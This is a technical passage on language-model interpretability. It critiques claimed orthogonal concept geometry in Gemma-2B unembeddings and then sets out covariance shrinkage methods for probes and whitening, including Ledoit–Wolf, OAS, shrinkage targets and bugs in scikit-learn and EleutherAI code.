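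The resulting vectors work on words not used to estimate them. When 70% of a list was used for estimation, most of the other 30% scored close to 1, the predicted value for members of the category, while random words scored close to 0. After the unembeddings were randomly reassigned to words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

Adding the animal vector to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. The paper's main claim, which Park and colleagues prove, is that if such vectors exist, the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. Across WordNet, the measured cosines between these directions were close to zero. The vectors for categories such as mammal, bird and fish also formed the corners of a simplex.

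Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on lists of emotion words and on five lists of about a hundred random words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The random lists produced the same right angles and simplices as the animal lists, although these shapes should mean nothing for random words. The animal lists also produced them when the unembedding matrix was random and untrained.

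Their explanation has two cases. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, and then any invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem. Take six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and declare a, b and c to be a category with a as a subcategory. The category's vector is the average (a + b + c)/3. Its inner product with a is 1/3 and its inner product with itself is also 1/3, so it is perpendicular to the difference between the two. (The critique uses the sum instead of the average, for which this relation fails, but the average is what the paper's choice of length gives.)

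Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the token vectors can't all be at exact right angles. But random vectors in d dimensions have cosines of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for Gemma-2B, so the same relations should hold approximately. The simplices are even easier to explain, because a handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost always form one.

Park replied to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. That version plotted joy words against axes for sadness and for all emotions, and concluded that joy and sadness were orthogonal without estimating a vector for joy. When Park included that vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times what random directions would give. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper has three.

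The first replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, which moves the cosines far from zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated vectors would fail this test too. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between their difference and the one subtracted is −0.71. But the test does show that near-orthogonality alone isn't enough to produce the result.

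In the second baseline, which uses shuffled unembeddings with complete word lists, the cosines stay close to zero. The critics are right about this case, because the calculation with tokens a to f applies to any words when the child's list is part of the parent's. No amount of shrinkage would remove this effect. If the vectors on a list are perpendicular and equally long, their average is perpendicular to every deviation from it, so C maps the average to zero and the inverse of the shrunk matrix only rescales it. The concept's vector is therefore the plain average at every shrinkage intensity above zero.

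The third baseline estimates each concept from its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample no longer contains all of the child's words. The shuffled cosines then fall to about −0.2, while the original ones stay near zero. For averages of perpendicular vectors, the expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter, so the drop is about the size expected by chance. The original unembeddings don't show this drop because words of the same category share a direction, so the choice of words hardly changes the average.

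That is good evidence of semantic structure, but weaker evidence for the specific right angles. If the children divide the parent's words among them, the parent's average is the weighted mean of the children's averages. The weighted differences between child and parent then sum to zero, so the weighted average of their inner products with the parent is zero whatever the geometry. Only the small size of the individual cosines supports the theorem. The steering results add little, since they use vectors estimated from the complete lists. Adding the plant-to-animal vector shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 and those between mammals and reptiles by −0.06, but these shifts are inner products of the same vectors.

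*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an account that fits both sides' evidence. Words close together in WordNet co-occur more often, and from this Nava and Wyart derive that the leading principal components separate broad categories first and finer ones later. They found this pattern in Gemma-2B's unembeddings and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. On their account, the hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't require exactly perpendicular concept vectors.

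None of this transfers directly to activations. Park and colleagues say that their whitening works only for the final layer and leave the inner layers as an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) takes a different approach to those layers, using linear maps that predict a parent concept's representation from its child's. With activations from only a few hundred prompts, the original method would lack the 256,000 vectors that made its first step sound, and whitening alone would turn the prompts into a simplex.

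## Computing how much to shrink

Any intensity ρ above zero makes the covariance matrix invertible, but the effect of whitening depends on how large ρ is. With 200 prompts, whitening left the points almost equally far apart at ρ = 0.1 but not at ρ = 0.9. Several formulas compute ρ from the same activations that give S, without held-out prompts or labels.

### The best intensity if Σ were known

The formulas are all designed to minimise the expected squared error of the estimate, summed over the entries of the matrix. The sum of the squared entries of a matrix A is its squared Frobenius norm, ‖A‖². If A is symmetric, this equals tr(A²), the sum of its squared eigenvalues.

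Let m be the average eigenvalue of Σ, and take mI as the target. The error of the shrunk matrix has two parts:

(1 − ρ)S + ρmI − Σ = (1 − ρ)(S − Σ) + ρ(mI − Σ).

S is correct on average, so the cross term vanishes when we square this and take the expectation. With b² for the expected squared error of S and a² = ‖Σ − mI‖² for the squared error of the target, what remains is

expected squared error = (1 − ρ)²b² + ρ²a².

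Setting the derivative to zero gives

ρ = b²/(a² + b²).

The shrunk matrix then has an expected squared error of (1 − ρ)b². As Ledoit and Wolf point out, the best intensity is therefore also the fraction of S's error that shrinkage removes.

In the two-dimensional example, Σ has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so m is 5 and a² is 16 + 16 = 32. For Gaussian data with a known mean, b² is (tr(Σ²) + (tr Σ)²)/n, which is 182/n here. With ten vectors, b² is 18.2 and the best intensity is 0.36, and shrinking by that amount reduces the expected error from 18.2 to 11.6. With 100 vectors, the best intensity is 0.05.

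### Estimating the intensity from the sample

Nobody knows a² and b² in practice, but they are only two numbers, and a sample that is far too small for estimating Σ can be large enough for estimating them. Ledoit and Wolf replace m by t = tr S/d, the average eigenvalue of S. The sum a² + b² is the expected squared distance between S and the target, so they estimate it by the observed distance,

‖S − tI‖² = tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d.

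To estimate b², they use the fact that S is the average of n matrices xₖxₖᵀ, one for each centred activation vector. The squared error of an average of n independent terms is the variance of one term divided by n, and the spread of the observed terms around S shows how large that variance is. The estimate is the sum of ‖xₖxₖᵀ − S‖² over all vectors, divided by n². If ℓₖ is the length of xₖ, this simplifies to

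Σ ℓₖ⁴/n² − tr(S²)/n.

Dividing by ‖S − tI‖² gives ρ, which Ledoit and Wolf cap at 1.

As a check, we can treat the four vectors in the example as a sample with known mean (2, 1). S then has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The squared lengths of the centred vectors are 18, 18, 2 and 2, so the fourth powers of the lengths sum to 656. The estimate of b² is 656/16 − 82/4 = 20.5, and ρ is 20.5/32, or 0.64.

The theory behind the formula assumes independent vectors from one distribution and lets n grow while d/n stays bounded. The coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ need bounded eighth moments on average, a condition that heavy-tailed activations may not meet. Products of different coordinates must also become uncorrelated on average. Under these conditions, no other mixture of S and the identity has a smaller expected error in the limit, even one whose weights are chosen using Σ itself. Ledoit and Wolf's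 simulations suggest that the limit is a good approximation from about 20 observations and 20 variables.

### Formulas that need only S and n

If the activations are Gaussian, one can estimate b² more precisely. *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (Chen, Wiesel and colleagues, 2009) derives two formulas for independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero.

For Gaussian data, the Rao–Blackwell theorem can be used to improve the Ledoit–Wolf estimator. The sample covariance S then contains all the sample's information about the true covariance Σ, but the Ledoit–Wolf intensity also depends on the lengths of the individual vectors, which add only noise. Averaging the Ledoit–Wolf estimator over all the samples that could have produced the same S removes this noise, and the theorem guarantees that the expected error does not increase.

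The other formula is oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS). It is derived from the expression for the best intensity when Σ is known. An iterative procedure replaces Σ in that expression with a guess, computes the shrunk matrix, uses that matrix as the next guess, and repeats. Chen and colleagues prove that the intensity converges to a value given by a formula in S, n and d, whatever intensity between 0 and 1 it starts from. In their simulations, OAS did better than the Rao–Blackwell version, especially when n was much smaller than d.

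A sample of one vector shows why a separate formula for small samples is useful. The single matrix xxᵀ equals its own average, so the Ledoit–Wolf estimate of b² is zero, which makes ρ zero. The Rao–Blackwell formula also gives ρ = 0. (The paper prints ρ = 1 for both methods, but its formulas give 0.) OAS gives ρ = 1, which replaces S with the target.

In *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator*, Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013) use random matrix theory to show, without assuming Gaussian data, that tr(S²) exceeds tr(Σ²) by about (tr Σ)²/n when d and n grow in proportion. This excess is b², so they estimate b² by (tr S)²/n.

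All four formulas divide an estimate of b² by the same quantity, tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d. The last column gives their results for the four vectors.

| Formula | Estimate of b² | Assumptions about the vectors | ρ in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledoit–Wolf | Σ ℓₖ⁴/n² − tr(S²)/n | bounded eighth moments | 0.64 |
| Rao–Blackwell | ((1 − 2/n) tr(S²) + (tr S)²)/(n + 2) | Gaussian | 0.73 |
| OAS | ((1 − 2/d) tr(S²) + (tr S)²)/(n + 1 − 2/d) | Gaussian | 0.78 |
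| Bodnar | (tr S)²/n | mixtures of independent components with slightly more than four moments | 0.78 |

Bodnar and colleagues' estimator, which they call distribution-free, relies on the strong assumption that each activation vector is a linear mixture of independent random components. Under this assumption, the squared lengths of the centred vectors stay close to their average when many directions carry the variance. Ledoit and Wolf do not assume this. Their estimate of b² is ((1 + v)(tr S)² − tr(S²))/n, where v is the variance of the squared lengths divided by the square of their mean. The two formulas therefore diverge when some activations are much longer than others.

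In Bodnar and colleagues' simulations, the two estimators performed almost identically. The data were Gaussian, with a third of the eigenvalues equal to 0.1, a third to 5 and a third to 10. That gives a participation ratio of 0.61d, so the variance was spread far more evenly than it usually is in activations.

Cross-validation is another way to set ρ. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) leaves out one vector at a time and finds the best ρ analytically, which avoids refitting the matrix n times for every candidate value.

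### The intensity depends on the participation ratio

Bodnar and colleagues give their formula for any fixed target T:

ρ = ((tr S)²‖T‖²/n) / (‖S‖²‖T‖² − (tr(ST))²).

The scale of T cancels out, so we can use T = tI. Then ‖T‖² and tr(ST) both equal (tr S)²/d, and cancelling this factor leaves

ρ = ((tr S)²/n) / (tr(S²) − (tr S)²/d).

The participation ratio of S is PR = (tr S)²/tr(S²). Dividing the numerator and the denominator by tr(S²) gives

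ρ = (PR/n)/(1 − PR/d).

With d = 4,096 and n = 200, a participation ratio of 100 gives an intensity of 0.51, and a participation ratio of 20 gives 0.10. Both cases have about 20 times as many dimensions as prompts, so a large d/n does not by itself mean that heavy shrinkage is needed. The table shows, for the same d and n, that the other formulas agree closely unless the participation ratio is very small. The Ledoit–Wolf column assumes that all centred vectors have the same length.

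| PR of S | Approximate PR of Σ | Ledoit–Wolf | Rao–Blackwell | OAS | Bodnar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 22 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| 180 | 1,800 | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.941 |

The second column corrects for the small sample. If R is the participation ratio of Σ, the excess of (tr Σ)²/n in tr(S²) means that 1/PR is about 1/R + 1/n. Substituting this into the formula gives

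ρ = 1/(1 + n(1/R − 1/d)),

which is close to R/(n + R) when R is far below d. So one should compare the number of prompts with the number of directions that carry the variance. At R = n, the sample and the target get about equal weight.

Ledoit and Wolf had already suggested almost the same comparison as a quick test of whether shrinkage is worthwhile. They compare d/n with the dispersion of the sample eigenvalues divided by their squared mean, which equals d/PR − 1. The ratio of these two quantities is exactly the participation-ratio formula.

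Quemy's measurements on encyclopedia text give an idea of realistic intensities. With 200 independent vectors, the participation ratio of 113 at the final layer of Pythia-70m (d = 512) implies an intensity of about 0.42. The ratio of 19 at the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B implies about 0.09, and the ratio of 1.02 at its middle layer implies only 0.005. These figures fit the theory poorly, because Bodnar and colleagues assume that the largest eigenvalue grows no faster than √d. A participation ratio of 19 with d = 3,584 means the largest eigenvalue is at least 189 times the average, whereas √d is about 60.

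The formula also explains why shrinkage made no difference to Bhandari and colleagues' probes. Even at their lowest ratio, 280 vectors per dimension, ρ is below 0.004 if the vectors are independent and R is less than half of d.

A high intensity need not mean that the sample is too small. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, R equals d and the best intensity is 1 for every n, since the target is exactly right. The user guide scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation* notes that the Ledoit–Wolf intensity approaches 1 in this case as the sample grows. (scikit-learn is a widely used Python library for machine learning.)

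### A good covariance can have a bad inverse

All these formulas minimise the error of the covariance matrix, but probes and whitening use its inverse. With a participation ratio of 20, 200 prompts and d = 4,096, the shrunk matrix has a variance of ρt, or 0.10t, in each of the 3,897 dimensions where the sample shows no variation. If the true variance in each of them is 0.01t, the estimate is ten times too large, and the inverse gives these dimensions a tenth of the weight they should have.

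This mistake hardly affects the squared error. Each of the 3,897 dimensions contributes (0.09t)², which adds up to about 32t². The expected squared error of S is about (tr S)²/n, or 84,000t², and nearly all of it comes from the high-variance directions. So the optimal ρ depends very little on whether the estimate is accurate in the low-variance directions. At this intensity, shrinkage removes only about 10% of the squared error, and its main benefit is making the matrix invertible.

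A researcher with held-out labels can instead choose the ρ at which the probe performs best on them, and this value may be far from the formula's. The formula is still a useful starting point when there are too few labels to compare many values of ρ reliably.

### Which n to use

The formulas above treat the mean as known. Estimating it from the same vectors uses up one degree of freedom, so we should divide by n − 1 when computing S and replace n with n − 1 in the formulas. *Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (2024) extends the Gaussian formulas to data with an unknown mean and to targets with unequal variances.

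With 200 prompts in one group, the correction changes ρ by about half a percent of its value. It matters much more for a within-class covariance, because each class mean uses a degree of freedom. The few-shot task with 77 classes and two examples of each has 154 residuals but only 77 degrees of freedom. Using n = 154 halves the intensity in Bodnar's formula, and we make the same error with the Ledoit–Wolf formula if we treat all 154 residuals as independent.

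The formulas give very different intensities when the covariance of a class with only two prompts is shrunk separately. With d in the thousands and n = 2, the intensity is 0 for Ledoit–Wolf, 0.25 for Rao–Blackwell, 0.5 for Bodnar and 0.67 for OAS. None of these values is informative, because the data contain only one direction.

### Shrinkage and ridge are the same up to scale

Some papers report a ridge λ instead of an intensity. To convert between them, take the factor 1 − ρ out of the shrunk matrix:

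(1 − ρ)S + ρtI = (1 − ρ)(S + λI), with λ = ρt/(1 − ρ).

Solving for the intensity gives

ρ = λ/(λ + tr S/d).

An intensity of 0.10 is therefore a ridge of about 0.11 times the average variance, and an intensity of 0.51 is a ridge of about 1.05 times. The factor 1 − ρ doesn't change the direction of an LDA probe, but it does change squared Mahalanobis distances. These are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ) with the shrunk matrix than with the ridge, so a detection threshold chosen for one will be wrong for the other.

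The same ridge λ can give very different shrinkage intensities ρ at different layers, because the scale of the activations differs. With λ = 0.01, ρ is 0.5 at a layer where the average variance is 0.01, but only 0.0001 at one where it is 100. Reporting ρ, or λ as a multiple of tr S/d, is better because either can be compared across layers and models.

### Inverting through an n × n system

With 200 prompts and d = 4,096, we never need to build the 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix. As before, X is the n × d matrix of centred activations and S = XᵀX/n. The n × n matrix K = XXᵀ contains the pairwise inner products of the activation vectors, and its non-zero eigenvalues are n times those of S.

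K is enough to compute the intensity. The participation ratio is (tr K)² divided by the sum of the squared entries of K, and tr S is tr K/n. The only other quantities in the Ledoit–Wolf formula are the squared lengths ℓₖ², which are the diagonal entries of K. Bodnar and colleagues describe that formula as slower than theirs because it requires a loop over the vectors, but the extra computation is negligible when K is used.

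To apply the inverse of the shrunk matrix to a vector u, such as the mean difference δ, we can use the Woodbury identity:

((1 − ρ)S + ρtI)⁻¹u = (1/(ρt)) · [u − Xᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹Xu], with λ = ρt/(1 − ρ).

If S uses a divisor of n − 1, then n − 1 also replaces n in nλ. From right to left, the steps are:

1. Multiply u by X, which gives n numbers.
2. Solve the n × n system with the matrix K + nλI.
3. Multiply the solution by Xᵀ, which gives a vector with d coordinates again.
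4. Subtract that vector from u and divide by ρt.

We can work the two-prompt example by hand. The centred vectors are (3, 3) and (−3, −3), so K has 18 on the diagonal and −18 elsewhere, and t is 9. With ρ = 0.5, nλ is 18. For δ = (2, 0), Xδ is (6, −6), and solving the system gives (1/9, −1/9). Multiplying this by Xᵀ gives (2/3, 2/3). Subtracting that from δ and dividing by ρt = 4.5 gives (8/27, −4/27). Inverting the shrunk matrix directly gives the same result. This vector points along (2, −1), which lies between δ and the ideal direction (5, −4).

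For 200 prompts, computing K takes about 160 million multiplications. Computing S would take about 3.4 billion, and factorising the shrunk matrix about 23 billion more. K also takes only 160 kilobytes in single precision, compared with 67 megabytes for S. Once n exceeds d, the d × d matrix is smaller, so it is better to work with that.

Whitening requires the inverse square root instead, which we can compute from the eigenvectors of K. Each unit eigenvector w of K with a nonzero eigenvalue gives a unit eigenvector Xᵀw/√(ns) of S, where s is the corresponding eigenvalue of S. Whitening scales the component along this direction by 1/√((1 − ρ)s + ρt), and any component perpendicular to all the rows of X by 1/√(ρt).

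Another way to avoid a large matrix is to reduce the dimension first. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) does this to detect defects in photographs of industrial products. The method projects image features onto their leading principal components, shrinks the covariance of the projected features toward a multiple of the identity, and whitens with the result. It also updates the covariance batch by batch, and the full pipeline reduces peak memory on a public benchmark from 5.41 to 2.78 gigabytes. But the projection discards the low-variance directions, which the n × n computation keeps with no extra work.

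### What the libraries compute

Two programs can both offer Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and still return different matrices. In scikit-learn's linear discriminant analysis, the default solver does not support shrinkage at all and raises an error if one asks for it. The other two solvers accept either a number or the setting "auto". According to the code in scikit-learn's *discriminant_analysis.py*, "auto" does the following for each class separately:

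1. It standardises the activations, so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 within the class.
2. It applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to the standardised activations.
3. It multiplies the result by the original standard deviations.

The program then averages the class matrices, weighted by class frequency. The target for a standardised class is the identity, which step 3 turns into a diagonal matrix of the class's own variances. This target differs from (tr S/d)I and leads to a different intensity. If one coordinate has 99% of the variance, the participation ratio is close to 1 and the formulas give very little shrinkage. Standardising gives all coordinates equal variance, which can greatly raise the participation ratio and the intensity.

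If the user enters a number instead of "auto", the program skips the standardising and shrinks each class's covariance matrix toward the identity times that class's average variance. Entering the same intensity that "auto" would have chosen therefore produces a different probe. Scikit-learn's guide *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* says that an intensity of 1 gives the diagonal matrix of variances, but in the current code this is true only of the target that "auto" uses. The classifier does not store the intensity that "auto" chooses, so reporting it requires repeating the computation outside the classifier.

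The same guide recommends OAS when the classes are Gaussian, saying that it will then classify more accurately. Passing OAS to the classifier as a custom estimator also skips the standardising, so any change in accuracy could come from the new target. The table above suggests that the formula will often matter less than the target. scikit-learn's *sklearn.covariance.OAS* states that the library leaves out the 2/d terms because they are tiny for large d. This is harmless with d = 4,096, but in the example with four vectors and d = 2 it raises the intensity from 0.78 to 1.

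Formulas that need only S and n are convenient when a program updates the covariance in batches without storing the activations. The Python library covar has a Rao–Blackwell function that takes only these two inputs. For Ledoit–Wolf, the program would also have to keep a running sum of ℓₖ⁴.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, publishes the code for LEACE in a library called concept-erasure. In 2023, the library switched from the Rao–Blackwell formula to a different one, as norabelrose (2023) describes in the GitHub discussion *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*. The discussion opens with a function for the Rao–Blackwell formula. A commenter noticed a wrong sign in the denominator, and norabelrose confirmed the mistake. The version now at the top of the discussion has the right sign but contains another error.

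The formula needs tr(S²), where S² is the matrix product of S with itself. The function computes `torch.trace(S_hat ** 2)`, and in PyTorch the operator `**` squares each entry separately. The trace then adds up only the squared variances on the diagonal and leaves out all the squared covariances. On standardised data every variance is 1, so this sum is d. The other term in the denominator, (tr S)²/d, is d²/d, which is also d. The denominator is therefore zero and the numerator is positive, so the ratio is infinite and the function caps it at 1. The result is the identity matrix, however strongly the coordinates are correlated and however large the sample is. (Rounding can also make the denominator slightly negative, in which case the function returns an intensity of 0.)

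This also happens with unstandardised data if the variances are equal. In the two-dimensional example both variances are 5, so the function returns an intensity of 1 instead of 0.73, which removes the correlation of 0.8 between the coordinates. When the variances are unequal, the intensity is still too high unless the covariances are all zero or the correct value is already 1. The error is smallest when a few coordinates have most of the variance.

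Later in the discussion, norabelrose reports switching the library to Bodnar's formula and posts the new function. It computes tr(S²) correctly, by summing the squares of all the entries of S, but it does not cap ρ at 1. Bodnar and colleagues say that the weight on S always lies between 0 and 1, which is true of its limiting value but not of every estimate from a finite sample. ρ exceeds 1 whenever the participation ratio is above nd/(n + d), or about 191 for 200 prompts and d = 4,096. Raw activations will rarely come near this, but activations already whitened with another covariance could.

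Without a cap on the intensity ρ, the formula can produce a matrix with negative eigenvalues. For example, if four vectors in two dimensions give an S with eigenvalues 6 and 4, the formula returns an intensity of 12.5, and the shrunk matrix has eigenvalues −6.5 and 16.5. A negative variance makes whitening impossible and can make squared Mahalanobis distances negative. Capping ρ at 1, as the earlier function did, prevents this.

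## Choosing the target and treating eigenvalues separately

In the 3,897 dimensions where 200 prompts show no variation, the shrunk matrix gives each direction ρ times its variance in the target T. Inverting the matrix gives these directions most of the weight, so the choice of target can matter more than the formula for ρ.

### The identity and the diagonal

The scaled identity tI, where t is the average variance, treats all directions alike. Shrinking S toward it preserves the eigenvectors of S and the order of its eigenvalues, and rotating the coordinates rotates the estimate in the same way. This target is a sensible default when nothing is known about the coordinates, but a poor choice when the average variance is far from the variance of most directions.

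The diagonal target consists of the variances on the diagonal of S, with zeros elsewhere. Shrinking toward it preserves the scale of every coordinate and shrinks only the covariances. This suits activations whose coordinates differ a lot in scale but are weakly correlated. The variances are easy to estimate, since 200 Gaussian activations give each one a standard error of about 10%.

Suppose three coordinates have variances of 100, 1 and 1. The second and third have a correlation of 0.8, and the first is uncorrelated with both. A concept shifts only the second coordinate, by δ = (0, 1, 0). The best probe direction is (0, 1, −0.8), which uses the third coordinate to subtract variation it shares with the second. The class means are 1.67 standard deviations apart along this direction, compared with 1.00 along δ. To isolate the effect of the target, we can shrink the true covariance instead of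 S.

| Target | Intensity ρ | Remaining correlation | Distance between class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| identity | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| diagonal | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| identity | 0.03 (best for n = 100) | 0.39 | 1.37 |
| diagonal | 0.76 (best for n = 100) | 0.19 | 1.17 |
| diagonal, standardised first | 0.05 (best for n = 100) | 0.76 | 1.66 |

At the same intensity of 0.10, the diagonal target is clearly better. The average variance is 34, so the identity target raises the two small variances from 1 to 4.3, which removes most of the correlation between those two coordinates.

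The last three rows use the intensity with the smallest expected squared error for 100 Gaussian activations. At this intensity, the diagonal target does worse than the identity unless we standardise first. The best intensity for the diagonal target is the total sampling variance of the covariances (4.03) divided by that total plus the sum of the squared true covariances (1.28). Almost all of the 4.03 comes from the first coordinate's sample covariances with the others, which are noisy even though the true covariances are zero. These should be shrunk heavily, but the same ρ also shrinks the correlation that the probe needs. Standardising prevents this by giving every pair of coordinates a similar influence on ρ.

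The diagonal target also relies on the high variance lying along a coordinate. If the direction with variance 100 were (1, 1, 1), each coordinate would have a variance of about 34, and the diagonal target would be almost the same as the scaled identity.

### Constant correlation and leading directions

The constant-correlation target keeps the sample variances and gives every pair of coordinates the sample's average correlation. This makes sense for share prices, which tend to rise and fall together. In the example above, it would give all three pairs a correlation of 0.27, which is wrong for each of them. There is also little reason to expect a common correlation in activations. In a Llama model, one can flip the sign of a coordinate, along with the weights that read or write it, without changing the model's output. This flips the sign of that coordinate's correlation with every other coordinate,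 so the average correlation depends partly on an arbitrary choice of signs. If positive and negative correlations roughly cancel, this target is nearly the same as the diagonal target.

Another target keeps a few leading eigenvectors of S and adds a diagonal matrix for the rest. It suits activations that are combinations of a few shared factors plus independent noise in each coordinate. Statisticians study a simple version called the spiked model, in which a few directions have high variance and all others have variance 1. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, give formulas for what a sample shows in this case. If ℓ is the true variance along a leading direction and c = d/n, the sample eigenvalue is about ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ − 1). The squared cosine between the sample eigenvector and the true one is about

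(1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ − 1)).

Both formulas require ℓ to exceed 1 + √c. Below that threshold, the sample eigenvector carries no information about the true direction. The paper assumes that d is at most n, but the formulas also hold when d exceeds n. With 200 prompts and d = 4,096, the threshold is 5.5.

| True variance ℓ | Sample eigenvalue | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | indistinguishable from noise | 0 |
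| 20 | 41.6 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 120.7 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,020.5 | 0.99 |

So this target is reliable for directions with hundreds of times the background variance, but poor for directions with only 20 times. It also treats everything else as independent noise, which is doubtful for language models. Quemy found that keeping only the top 32 directions of GPT-2 small badly damaged its predictions, so the remaining directions contain more than noise.

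The noise variance can vary between directions. In *Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise*, Leeb and Romanov (2018) whiten the data with the noise covariance, shrink the eigenvalues and undo the whitening. They show that whitening improves the estimated leading directions for generic signals. The method needs a good estimate of the noise covariance, which 200 prompts cannot provide.

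### A general corpus as the target

The shrinkage target can be C, the covariance of activations on a large body of general text. Shrinking toward C keeps its correlations and low-variance directions, while the task prompts correct the estimate where they provide enough data. C is a poor target when activations vary differently on general text than on the task prompts, as may happen when the prompts end in a chat template.

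Shrinking toward C is equivalent to whitening with C, shrinking toward the identity and undoing the whitening:

C^½ [(1 − ρ) C^−½ S C^−½ + ρtI] C^½ = (1 − ρ)S + ρtC,

where t is now the average eigenvalue of the whitened sample covariance. The diagonal target has the same relation to standardising. Choosing a target therefore amounts to choosing the units in which all directions should count equally.

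The two routes give the same family of matrices but can give very different intensities. Suppose C is accurate except along its top direction, where the task prompts vary much less. In the original units, that one error is enough to give a low ρ, say 0.1. The estimate then gives every direction that the 200 prompts do not cover only a tenth of its variance in C, although C was right about those directions. After whitening, an error in one direction counts for much less. The earlier formula ρ = 1/(1 + n(1/R − 1/d)) applies, with R now the participation ratio of the whitened population. Text that varies exactly like the corpus has R = d and an intensity of 1, so the estimate is C itself. With R = 200, the intensity is 0.51.

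### Shrinking toward several targets

Nobody has to settle on one target. Bartz, Höhne and Müller (2014), in *Multi-Target Shrinkage*, mix S with any number of them:

(1 − ρ₁ − … − ρ_K)S + ρ₁T₁ + … + ρ_K T_K.

The intensities must be non-negative and sum to at most 1. The best ones minimise ½ρᵀAρ − hᵀρ, where ρ is now the list of intensities. The entry of A for targets k and l is the sum, over all matrix entries, of the products of T_k − S and T_l − S. The diagonal of A measures how far each target is from S, and the other entries show whether two targets differ from S in the same way. The entry h_k is the total sampling variance of S, minus any covariance between S and T_k. Standard software solves this quadratic program quickly. With a single target that doesn't depend on the sample, the solution is h/A, the same ratio as in the Ledoit–Wolf formula.

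In one simulation, Bartz and colleagues used the identity and the covariances of four other data sets as shrinkage targets, and rotated the eigenvectors of those four covariances away from the correct ones. When the rotations were small, the method used all five targets and did better than shrinking toward any one of them alone. When they were large, it gave about the same estimate as shrinking toward the identity alone, so the poor targets did little harm.

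High-variance directions can also degrade this method. Bartz and colleagues multiplied the largest eigenvalue by 100 in a direction that did not help distinguish the classes. All the targets agreed with the data along that direction, so even the bad ones received too much weight, and classification got much worse. Whitening the data before computing the intensities prevented this. Whitening helped even without the inflated eigenvalue, because it makes the intensities depend on many directions instead of a few and vary less between samples.

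They also tested the method on 55-electrode brain recordings from 80 people who imagined two kinds of movement. Each person's shrinkage targets were the other people's covariance matrices. Plain multi-target shrinkage failed because some targets looked too good along the leading directions. They then rescaled the first five principal components to the variance of the sixth, but only while computing the shrinkage intensities. With ten training trials, this version classified the imagined movements significantly better than all the alternatives.

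That partial rescaling is worth copying when n is below d. Full whitening with S would make all of S's non-zero eigenvalues equal, and with 200 prompts and d = 4,096, the shrinkage intensity toward the identity target would be 1 regardless of the data. Whitening with a corpus covariance avoids this.

### Correcting each eigenvalue separately

Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue toward the average by the same fraction, the intensity ρ, so no single ρ corrects both the top eigenvalue and the others in the spiked example. With one direction of variance 100, 200 prompts and d = 4,096, the best intensity is about 0.90. This reduces the top sample eigenvalue from 120.7 to 13, far below the true variance. The other non-zero eigenvalues, which average about 21, become about 3 when they should be close to 1.

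Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors of S but corrects each eigenvalue separately. If uᵢ is a sample eigenvector, the value with the smallest squared error is uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, the true variance along uᵢ. Computing it seems to require Σ, but random matrix theory shows that for large d and n it depends only on the distribution of the sample eigenvalues. Ledoit and Wolf (2020), in *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, replace a sample eigenvalue x by

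x / ([πcx f(x)]² + [1 − c − πcx H(x)]²).

Here c is d/n, and f is the density of the sample eigenvalues, estimated with a smoothed histogram. H is the Hilbert transform of f. It is strongly positive at x if many eigenvalues are slightly larger than x, and strongly negative if many are slightly smaller. The formula therefore pulls each eigenvalue toward nearby ones, and distant ones have little effect.

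In one of their examples, 2,500 true eigenvalues are 0.8 and 1,500 are 2, so the average is 1.25. A sample eigenvalue of 1.1 probably belongs to the lower group and should move down, but linear shrinkage moves it up toward 1.25. In a simulation with d = 200 and n = 600, linear shrinkage achieved 50% of the improvement possible without changing the eigenvectors, and the nonlinear formula achieved 97%. With d = 10,000 and n = 30,000, the computation took less than two minutes.

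Those samples have three vectors per dimension, many more than a few hundred prompts provide. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, say that linear shrinkage captures most of the possible gain when d/n is large or the true eigenvalues are similar, and very little in the opposite case. Activations from few prompts have a large d/n but very unequal eigenvalues, so this rule does not show which method to use. The theory behind the 2020 formula requires all true eigenvalues to stay within fixed bounds as d grows, which is doubtful for a layer where one direction has almost all the variance.

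### What to do with the zero eigenvalues

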